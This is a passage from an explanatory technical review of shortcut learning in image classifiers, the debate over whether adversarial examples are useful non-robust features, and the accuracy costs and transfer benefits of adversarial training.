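| ForAug | ImageNet, DeiT-B | 81.9% → 81.9% | Renditions: 45.6% → 47.7% |
| Random 20% of pixels deleted | CIFAR-10, several networks | 1.0 to 2.6 points lower | Damaged images: 5.3 to 6.3 points higher |
| Gradually improving images, accuracy version | ecoset, ResNet-50 | 63.0% → 65.0% | Higher on distortions |
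| Gradually improving images, balanced version | ecoset, ResNet-50 | 63.0% → 58.7% | At least double on many strong distortions |
| AutoBackSwap | Waterbirds, all training backgrounds matching | – | 68.4% → 95.1% |

All the networks in the table that gained in-distribution accuracy also trained on ordinary photographs, mostly towards the end, so they could still use texture and backgrounds. The networks that trained only on stylised images or random backgrounds lost 13 to 16 points on ordinary photographs. A plausible explanation for the gains is that the edited images made the networks learn additional cues, which they could combine with the usual ones.

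### Correcting shortcuts with little data

Someone who wants to correct a shortcut often has few images and no shifted test set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods under these conditions. Their training sets were small and had very strong shortcuts, and the validation images they used to choose settings had the same shortcuts.

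Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method. It uses a program that changes an image just enough to alter the network's prediction, which reveals the cue behind that prediction. It then adds such images to the training set to break the link between the shortcut and the label. Like background swapping, it creates examples that the original data lack.

The other four methods need each image labeled by whether it contains the shortcut. People rarely have time to do this, and an automatic tool for grouping the images worked poorly when the shortcut was complex or very few images lacked it.

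Choosing the settings was also unreliable, because the validation sets contained few images in which the shortcut failed. For example, if 5% of 200 validation images have a mismatched background, a single image changes the accuracy on that group by 10 percentage points. Overall validation accuracy is no substitute for accuracy on that group. In Roder and Schweighofer's Waterbirds experiments, the networks with and without the extra augmentation had similar validation accuracy, but in the test without mismatched training images, one had less than half the other's worst-group accuracy.

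## Adversarial patterns as useful features: the relabelling experiment

People can see backgrounds and textures and judge whether a network should use them, but networks also respond to patterns too faint for people to notice. Adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image chosen to make a network misclassify it, exploit this. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of these faint patterns also predict the class of ordinary images, so a network that ignores them would lose useful information. Many researchers had regarded the perturbations as a symptom of defects that better training would remove, because they usually look like random noise.

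### Making a perturbation

The usual method is projected gradient descent. A program calculates how each pixel value affects the loss for a chosen target class, then shifts the values slightly to make that class more probable. It repeats this many times, scaling the total change back whenever it exceeds a set limit.

Ilyas and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation by squaring the change in every pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root. With pixel values from 0 to 1, their limit for CIFAR-10 was 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by about 0.009, or 2.3 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Their standard ResNet-50 classified 95.3% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 4.5% after perturbations of size 0.25 and none after perturbations of size 0.5.

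### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions cover two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- A feature is *ρ*-useful, for some *ρ* above zero, if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is at least *ρ*.
- A useful feature is *γ*-robustly useful, for some *γ* above zero, if the average of *y* × *f*(*x* + *δ*) is at least *γ* even when an adversary chooses the worst allowed perturbation *δ* for each image.
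- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is *ρ*-useful for some *ρ* clearly above zero, but the adversary can make the average negative.

For example, suppose each of an image's 3,072 values averages 0.005 above the overall mean in one class and 0.005 below it in the other, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single value then predicts the class correctly only 52% of the time. The sum of all the values is right 99.7% of the time, because the small differences add up faster than the noise. As a feature, the sum has a usefulness of 0.94.

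With a limit of 0.5, an adversary can shift every value by 0.009 in the wrong direction, which more than cancels the difference between the classes. The sum then gives the correct class only 1.3% of the time, and the average of *y* × *f* falls to −0.76, so the feature is non-robust. If the values differed from the mean by 0.1 instead of 0.005, the same perturbation would remove only 9% of the difference, and the feature would be robust.

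Standard training does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature, because either can lower the loss. If a visible shape identified the class in 90% of these images, a network that used only the shape would score 90%, while one that used the faint pattern would score at least 99.7%. Adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features by perturbing the training images.

### A training set rebuilt from robust features

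Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They could not edit features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a guide:

1. Take a training image and record the network's internal values in the layer just before the final classification.
2. Choose another training image at random, without regard to its class.
3. Adjust the second image over 1,000 steps until it produces nearly the same internal values as the first.
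4. Add the adjusted image to the new training set with the first image's label.

The new image should contain the features that the guiding network uses. Any other features come from the random starting image, so they should be unrelated to the label. As a control, the researchers built another set the same way, but with a standard network as the guide. They then trained new networks and tested them on the original test images.

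| Training images | Training method | Ordinary test images | Perturbations of size 0.25 | Perturbations of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with an adversarially trained network | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with a standard network | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust set produced a partly robust network, so a network's weakness against perturbations depends on its training images as well as its training method. Training on the robust set also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 9.9 percentage points. Rebuilding the images may account for most of this loss, since training on the control set, which should have kept the non-robust features, lowered accuracy by 7.6 points.

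Images in the control set mostly resemble the random images they started from, so their labels look wrong to people. The network trained on them still reached 87.7% accuracy. Networks with other architectures gave similar results, so the rebuilt images did not simply encode the guiding network's weights.

### The relabelling experiment

The main experiment tests whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from:

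1. Train a ResNet-50 normally on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In the random-label set, the target is random. In the fixed-label set, it is always the next class on the list, so every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Perturb the image until the ResNet-50 assigns it to the target class, keeping the change within the limit.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
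5. Train a new network on only these images, then test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

The researchers also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
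| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-label set gives the clearest evidence. In that set, every image labelled "deer" looks like a cat to a person. A network could fit these labels by learning that a cat's shape means "deer", but it would then call ordinary cats deer and get almost every test image wrong. The new network classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so it must have used something that the perturbed cats share with ordinary deer, and only the perturbation linked those cats to deer.

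If the perturbations had exploited a quirk of the first network unrelated to real deer, the new network could still have learned to detect them. But this would not have helped it recognise deer in the test images, which contain no perturbations.

The new network still used visible features to some extent. It gave the shifted label, for example "deer" for an ordinary cat, on 16.2% of the test images. Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the experiment with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network, which should contain fewer non-robust features. Accuracy fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with fixed labels. In the fixed-label case, the network gave the shifted label on 65.5% of the test images, so it had mostly learned from visible features.

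The training settings were hard to choose because accuracy on validation images with wrong labels does not indicate how well a network will do on ordinary images. The researchers also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar images, to check that they had not tuned them to one test set. Accuracy there was 55% with random labels and 44% with fixed labels.

Other researchers reproduced the effect. Two of the commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but wrote their own versions of the experiment, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). None of the commentators reported a failed replication.

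The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one network also fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-label set. When given standard training instead, the designs that had scored higher on ordinary test images were also more easily fooled by examples made for the original ResNet-50. Networks trained on the same kind of data may learn similar non-robust features, which would explain this result.

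### Leakage of robust features

One objection is that a perturbation can slightly change robust features too. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by 0.1. If the researchers assign labels at random, the feature is initially unrelated to the label. Perturbing each image towards its new label then raises the feature by 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 for those labelled "dog". A new network could learn the correct rule from this small difference.

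*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model trained on the random-label set using only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. This is a minimum estimate, since more complex robust features could leak more information. Leakage may therefore explain a substantial part of the 63.3% accuracy in the original experiment.

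The same test on the fixed-label set gave 6.8%, which is below chance. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say they designed the fixed-label set partly to avoid this problem. A cat's feature falls only from 1 to 0.9, so it still clearly indicates a cat, but the image is labelled as another class. Learning from this feature would make the network worse on ordinary images. The fixed-label result is therefore stronger evidence, although its accuracy is lower.

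### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found perturbations that fool one network without providing useful information about the target class. Nakkiran trained a target network and ten others of the same design on CIFAR-10, then searched for perturbations that made the target network choose the wrong class while the other ten still chose the right one.

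Nakkiran compared these perturbations with ordinary ones and built a fixed-label set with each kind. In one pair of sets, any single pixel value could change by at most 8/255, and in the other, the perturbation's total size could be at most 2.5.

| Perturbation | Fooled the target network | Fooled a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the fixed-label set | Answers that followed the shifted labels |
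|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8/255 per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, total size 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, total size 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network about as well as ordinary adversarial perturbations, but they rarely fooled another network. Networks trained on the perturbed images learned to associate the visible features with the wrong labels and did worse than chance on ordinary images. Nakkiran concluded that adversarial examples can be features or bugs, depending on how one finds them.

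Engstrom, Ilyas and their co-authors accept this result but reply that they did not mean to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Earlier theoretical work, they note, had already shown that some can come from overfitting. They argue that fixing a network's defects would not remove its vulnerability as long as it also uses fragile but informative patterns. They add that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks, and that a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images, which supports the proposed link between transfer and useful features.

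Nakkiran's result also works as a control for the original experiment. It shows that matching the labels to the first network's predictions is not enough for a fixed-label set to produce good accuracy. The perturbations must also contain information that is useful on other images.

The replies also emphasise that networks in the original experiment followed non-robust features more often than visible ones (43.7% versus 16.2%). Nakkiran's results show that this preference depends on the set-up. With ordinary perturbations limited to 8/255 per value, the network followed the visible features more often, but its accuracy of 23.7% was still far above the 2.5% obtained with Nakkiran's perturbations.

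Nakkiran also showed that overfitting can make a network fragile when the data contain no obvious fragile features. The task was to tell almost entirely black images from almost entirely white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to each pixel value. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, switched its answer on almost all test images after changes of only 0.01. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

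### Learning from a network's mistakes

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 for only two passes through CIFAR-10, which gave 63.1% test accuracy. He then kept the 18,768 training images it misclassified and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on only these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

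In another version of the experiment, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these labelled pictures recognised 91% of ordinary digits. Wallace argues that the relabelling experiment is another case of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The labels contain information about what the first network has learned, even when they are wrong.

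Ilyas and colleagues respond that distillation of this kind is consistent with their view. If a network mistakes a horse on grass for a frog because it associates green with frogs, a new network trained on that wrong label learns the same association, which also helps it recognise real frogs. The new network would not do well on ordinary images if the first network had learned only useless features.

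Wallace's experiments show that learning from wrong labels does not require invisible patterns. But they do not explain the fixed-label result, because there a rule sets the label regardless of which class the unperturbed image resembles. A horse gets the same new label whether it stands on grass or sand, so the useful information must come mainly from the perturbation.

### Problems with the definition

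The formal definition of a non-robust feature covers more than Ilyas and colleagues intended. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) showed that a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one also meets the definition. Suppose the robust feature has a usefulness of 0.9 and a perturbation barely changes it, but a perturbation can shift the useless feature by 5. A mixture of 0.8 times the first and 0.6 times the second has a usefulness of 0.72, which an adversary can lower to about −2.3. All of the mixture's information about the class comes from the robust feature.

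Goh's other construction is closer to the intended meaning. It combines many fragile features, each almost useless alone, into one useful feature, as in the example with 3,072 pixel values. When Goh looked for features that separate frogs from trucks in CIFAR-10, individual high-frequency patterns were fragile and predicted the class poorly. Useful non-robust features appeared only when Goh combined patterns.

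Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because by that definition every dataset has non-robust features. Any robust feature has a fragile counterpart that gives the same values on all real images and differs only on perturbed ones.

The relabelling experiment avoids part of this problem. In Goh's mixture, a perturbation would change only the useless component, and the robust component would still indicate the original class. A network trained on the fixed-label set would associate the robust component with the wrong label and fail on ordinary images. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses. Goh and the original researchers agree, however, that there is still no precise definition.

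### Other ways of learning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful beyond ordinary training with labels. They used the rebuilding method to make robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. They then trained networks on these images in three ways that do not use labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal values for two altered copies of the same image.
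- Masked image modelling trains a network to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion training teaches a network to remove added noise.

To test what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its internal values, using the labels of the rebuilt images, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They divided this by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. On TinyImageNet, non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.645 with ordinary labelled training and 0.141 with diffusion.

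Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Features extracted from networks trained without labels did not transfer well to other methods either. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

This result shows a limit to how general the features are, but it does not show that they are useless for classification. Diffusion and contrastive learning do not reward a network for keeping every faint pattern that predicts a label, so a network may discard some of these patterns. Li and colleagues also use the term "shortcut" in an unusual sense, because they changed the training method, not the test images.

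They also questioned the robustness of networks trained on the robust set. Against a stronger collection of attacks, with a total perturbation size of 0.5, a network trained with labels scored 18.9%, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had found. Accuracy dropped to about 12% when each value could change by up to 4/255, partly because the total size of these perturbations can reach 0.87. After contrastive learning on a robust set, accuracy under such perturbations was only 0.2%.

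### Interference between features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that adversarial examples arise largely from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

A layer with 20 units describes an image with 20 numbers. If each feature is a direction in this 20-dimensional space, at most 20 features can be at right angles to one another. A network can represent 100 features by letting their directions overlap, but each feature then slightly changes the apparent strength of others. This usually does little harm if only a few features are present in any one image, and the network can also cut off weak signals with a threshold.

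An adversary can combine many small effects into a large one. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features. Raising each of those by 0.1 raises the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as if the target were fully present. The change may look like noise because it combines many features that are unrelated except for their overlap with the target.

Gorton and Lewis tested this with small networks that had to store 100 artificial features in 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the features were made rarer, the networks packed in more of them and generally became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Adversarial training reduced both the packing and the vulnerability. However, vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in pairs with opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

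The evidence from image classifiers is less direct, because nobody can yet count a real network's features or control how tightly it packs them. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's internal values as a combination of a few features. With the same number of features, the autoencoders approximated these values more accurately for adversarially trained ResNet-18s than for the standard one, which suggests that the adversarially trained networks' features overlap less. In the last group of layers, ordinary images activated 126 of the autoencoder's features on average. Images perturbed by projected gradient descent activated 351, while those perturbed by a weaker, single-step attack activated 128.

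The interference account does not necessarily conflict with the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a perturbation towards "deer" combines weak traces of many features that are useful on real images, so a new network can learn from them. They did not repeat the experiment to test this explanation, and they acknowledge that superposition may be only one of several causes.

### Features and quirks in the same attack

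Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how often each explanation applies. They call an adversarial example a bug if it exploits a quirk of one network without adding or removing features of the data.

To tell the two apart, they trained four more networks of the same design from different random starts. They measured how much the perturbation changed these networks' average prediction, then divided that change by the typical difference in prediction between real images from the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changed the other networks' predictions as much as a real change of class would, while a score near 0 suggests that it exploited a quirk of the attacked network.

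The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that scored below 0.1.

| Largest change per pixel value | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Many of the smallest successful perturbations therefore exploited quirks, while larger ones mostly changed features that several networks used. This is consistent with Nakkiran's finding that perturbations of 8/255 can exploit quirks, because Nakkiran deliberately searched for such perturbations and ordinary attacks rarely find them at that size.

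Perturbations made by Nakkiran's method were also easier to undo. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the perturbed images, examples made by this method returned to the correct label 86% of the time, while ordinary adversarial examples with changes of up to 16/255 kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

The researchers also repeated the relabelling experiment. Accuracy on ordinary images was 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed labels. When they used Nakkiran's method to make the perturbations, the figures were only 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively. Their score assumes that a pattern shared by several networks comes from the data, but networks of the same design could also share a quirk. Crawford and colleagues note that the two kinds of example probably form a continuum.

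Their results also cast doubt on the robust training set. A network trained on their version scored 2.0% against perturbations of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most successful attacks on it changed shared features, so it had apparently learned non-robust features from images meant to exclude them. This may be because robust features are partly built from fragile ones. If so, the accuracy of a network trained on the robust set does not show how well a network would do with robust features alone.

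### Ordinary and shifted tests

The relabelling experiments show that some patterns too faint for people to notice generalise to new images from the same source. Networks learned from these patterns even when the visible features pointed to the wrong class, and several groups reproduced the effect. Ignoring such patterns can therefore lower accuracy on an in-distribution test, just as ignoring an informative background can.

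The size of this loss is harder to determine. The 43.7% accuracy measures what a network can learn from the perturbations when the visible features are misleading. Non-robust features do not necessarily account for 43.7 points of an ordinary network's 95.3%, because robust features may supply much of the same information. The experiments also do not show that useful features explain every adversarial example, since Nakkiran and Crawford and colleagues found many that depend on one network's quirks.

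There is little evidence about whether non-robust features help on shifted test sets. The networks in the original experiment did about as well as expected or better on CIFAR-10.1, but its images closely resemble those of CIFAR-10. Sketches or photographs from a different camera might not contain the same faint patterns.

Nakkiran points out that the fixed-label result also implies a way to sabotage a dataset. Someone who controls the training images perturbs each one towards the next class but keeps its correct label, so the faint pattern for "deer" always appears with the label "cat" and becomes a shortcut to that label. By the original figures, a network trained on these images would give the previous class on the list for 43.7% of ordinary test images, labelling deer as cats and cats as birds.

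## Adversarial training: what ignoring fragile features costs and gains

If non-robust features help a network classify ordinary images, a network that learns to ignore them should lose accuracy. Adversarial training tests this because it pushes a network towards features that remain predictive under small perturbations. It usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, though not always, and the features the network learns can be more useful for other tasks.

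### A min-max problem

Standard training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that still give a low average loss after an adversary has changed each image in the most harmful way allowed. In symbols, it solves

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in Δ of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ],

where *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its label, *L* for the loss and Δ for the set of allowed perturbations. E is the average over the data. In practice, the program alternates between the two parts. For each batch, it searches for perturbations that raise the loss, then shifts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

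A linear classifier shows why adversarial training makes a model discard information. Suppose a feature is higher by *η* on average when the label is +1 and lower by *η* when it is −1. Giving the feature a positive weight *w* adds *wη* to the score of the correct class on average. An adversary who can change every feature by up to *ε* can subtract *wε*. If *ε* is larger than *η*, the feature lowers the correct class's average score during training, so its best weight is zero. The classifier therefore ignores every feature whose link to the label, measured by *η*, is weaker than the adversary's limit *ε*.

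### A model of the trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a simple model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The model has two equally common labels, +1 and −1. One robust feature equals the label with probability *p* and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of *d* weak features is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of *η* times the label, where *η* = *c*/√*d*.

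If *p* = 95%, *c* = 3 and *d* = 10,000, then *η* is 0.03. A single weak feature is right only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1/√*d* = 0.01. Because this mean is three standard deviations from zero, the average has the right sign with probability Φ(3), or about 99.9%.

If an adversary shifts every weak feature by 2*η* = 0.06 in the wrong direction, the mean becomes −0.03 and accuracy falls to Φ(−3), or about 0.1%. This attack hardly affects the robust feature, because changing its sign takes a shift of more than 1. A classifier that uses only the robust feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, which is about five percentage points below the accuracy of averaging the weak features on ordinary data.

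No classification rule avoids the trade-off. Suppose the robust feature indicates +1 while the weak features indicate −1. On ordinary data, this almost always means that the label is −1 and the robust feature is wrong, which happens in 5% of cases. Under attack, it usually means that the label is +1 and the adversary has shifted the weak features, which can happen in the other 95%. The classifier can't distinguish the two situations, so it must give the same answer in both. Each percentage point of accuracy it gains on ordinary data by following the weak features therefore lowers its accuracy under attack by 19 points.

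Tsipras and colleagues proved more generally that if a classifier's error on ordinary data is at most *δ*, its accuracy under attack is at most *δ* × *p*/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 95%, a classifier that is 96% accurate on ordinary data can be at most 76% accurate under attack, and one that is 99% accurate can reach only 19%. They also showed that, for a standard kind of linear classifier, adversarial training sets the weights of all weak features to zero.

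### Weak features and scarce data

Weak inputs hurt accuracy in Trunk's example because the classifier has to estimate their weights from a limited number of samples. In the trade-off model, the weak features hurt accuracy only under attack, and a classifier that knows the right weights always does better with them on ordinary data.

Applying the formula from Trunk's example to the 10,000 weak features combines the two effects. A classifier that estimates their weights from 100 samples is about 81% accurate on new ordinary data, compared with 95% using the robust feature alone. Its accuracy rises to 98% with 1,000 samples and 99.8% with 10,000. Below about 480 samples, ignoring the weak features gives higher accuracy even if nobody attacks the classifier.

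Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on images. When they trained networks on small subsets of MNIST, adversarial training raised accuracy on ordinary test images. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The researchers suggest that small changes to pixel values matter less for recognising digits, so a good digit classifier should ignore them anyway. The benefit shrank as the training sets grew, and with enough images adversarial training lowered accuracy.

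They also found that a linear classifier can be robust without adversarial training if it receives fewer pixels. They ranked the pixels of handwritten 5s and 7s by how closely each was linked to the label, then trained ordinary classifiers on only the highest-ranked ones. Adding lower-ranked pixels raised accuracy on unaltered images but lowered accuracy under attack. With few pixels, the classifier was more robust than an adversarially trained one.

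### The cost on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In early experiments, adversarial training caused large drops in accuracy on unperturbed images. Tsipras and colleagues reported that a ResNet with standard training scored 92.2% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.6% when the adversary could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, to 86.5% at 4/255 and to 79.6% at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 classified 41.9% of the perturbed images correctly, while the standard network classified none correctly. Adding unperturbed images to each training batch raised accuracy on unperturbed images from 79.6% to 84.7% but lowered accuracy under attack to 37.6%.

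More recent robust networks do better on both measures. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported what was then a record for ImageNet, with 38.6% accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255 and 74.4% on ordinary images. By 2024, the best figures were 62.1% under attack and 78.8% on ordinary images.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with models trained in the standard way. The robust models come from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every entry with the same four attacks. The table gives the accuracy of the most robust model in each category. The last column gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy across the robust models for which Bunzel found a standard model of the same design.

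| Dataset | Limit on the attack | Most robust model, ordinary images | Most robust model, under attack | Best standard model, ordinary images | Average loss, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Total size 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
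| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The comparison with the best standard model exaggerates the loss of accuracy from robust training, because that model may be larger or have had more training data. Comparing models of the same design is fairer, but it makes the loss look smaller than it is, for two reasons. First, for many ImageNet designs, Bunzel used standard models trained with the original recipe, although newer recipes give higher accuracy. Modern training raised the accuracy of the ResNet-50 discussed earlier, for example, from 76.1% to about 80%. Second, about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 category used extra training data.

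In Bunzel's comparison, a few robust models had higher ordinary accuracy than the standard models they were matched with, but by no more than 0.4 points. The newest robust model in the comparison dates from 2024. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes a newer method that raises accuracy on both ordinary and perturbed images. However, its baselines are other adversarially trained networks, so the improvement does not show that adversarial training no longer lowers ordinary accuracy.

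### How much of the cost comes from lost features?

Useful features that the network no longer uses probably explain only part of the accuracy lost in adversarial training, although the trade-off model attributes the whole loss to them. The robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison averaged 62.6% accuracy on ordinary images in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024. The photographs did not change, so better designs and training must have recovered accuracy that earlier networks had lost unnecessarily.

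Part of the loss may also come from the mismatch between training and test images. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained an EfficientNet-B3 network only on perturbed ImageNet images. It scored 78.2% on ordinary images, compared with 81.7% for standard training. When they trained it on perturbed images first and ordinary images afterwards, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. This result does not fully separate the two explanations, because the second stage also let the network learn fragile features again.

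One entry in Bunzel's comparison combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one. Its ordinary accuracy, about 95.2%, is the highest of all the robust CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 category, which suggests that fragile features matter.

### AdvProp

Xie and colleagues wanted the benefits of perturbed images without the cost. Their method, AdvProp, changes how the network uses batch normalisation, a step that rescales the network's internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch. Perturbed and ordinary images produce different means and variances, so a mixed batch gives statistics that suit neither kind. AdvProp therefore keeps separate statistics for each:

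1. Take a batch of ordinary images and perturb them to raise the loss, using the normalisation for perturbed images.
2. Run the ordinary images through the network with the ordinary normalisation.
3. Run the perturbed images through the same network with their own normalisation.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights. The two kinds of image share all the weights outside the normalisation steps.

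After training, the researchers discard the normalisation for perturbed images. The table compares the method with standard training and with training on clean and perturbed images using shared normalisation statistics.

| Network | Standard training | Both kinds of image, shared statistics | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

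The ResNets needed the separate statistics to improve, and lost accuracy without them. For the large EfficientNet-B7, almost all of the gain came from adding perturbed images alone. Larger networks generally benefited more. EfficientNets smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 points, and the smallest did best with the weakest perturbations. An even larger network, EfficientNet-B8, rose from 84.8% to 85.5%, which was then the best result on ImageNet without extra data.

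AdvProp also raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on test sets that differ from the training data, from 37.7% to 44.7% on a collection of unusually difficult photographs and from 21.8% to 26.6% on stylised images.

These gains seem to arise mainly because the perturbed images act as data augmentation and reduce overfitting, much as stylised or recombined images do when training also includes ordinary ones. The AdvProp network also trains on ordinary images and can still use fragile features, so the gains do not show that ignoring those features helps networks classify ordinary photographs. When Xie and colleagues tested the same trained networks with the normalisation for perturbed images, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1.9 to 3.4 points.

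Later work supports the basic result, though not for every kind of network or training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) repeated the method with a ResNet-50 and gained 0.8 points on ImageNet. *RobustART* (2021) tested a simpler scheme with very small perturbations and only partly adversarial training. This raised the ordinary accuracy of vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which combine image patches without attention, but lowered that of convolutional networks. The paper also suggests that perturbed images can be too hard for a transformer to fit when its training already includes heavy augmentation. Modern training recipes rely on such augmentation, so AdvProp's gain may be smaller with them.

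### Better starting points for new tasks

People often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a task with fewer images, which is called transfer learning. A network with higher ImageNet accuracy is usually a better starting point. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that adversarially trained networks often transfer better than normally trained ones, despite their lower ImageNet accuracy.

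They tested ResNets of four sizes on 12 tasks in two ways. In the first, they kept the network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its internal values. In the second, they continued training the whole network on the new task. The table gives the accuracy of the best standard and best robust network on five of the tasks.

| New task | Fixed network: standard | Fixed network: robust | Whole network: standard | Whole network: robust |
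|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Types of food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

Across the 12 tasks, the robust networks were on average 5.2 points more accurate when the network stayed fixed, although the two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the total gain. The advantage was only 0.8 points when the whole network could adapt. Robust networks were also better starting points for locating and outlining objects.

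The comparison slightly favours the robust networks, because the researchers trained them with many limits on the perturbation and chose the best limit for each task. Some limits were so small that the resulting networks were almost standard. The best limit was a total size of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most other tasks.

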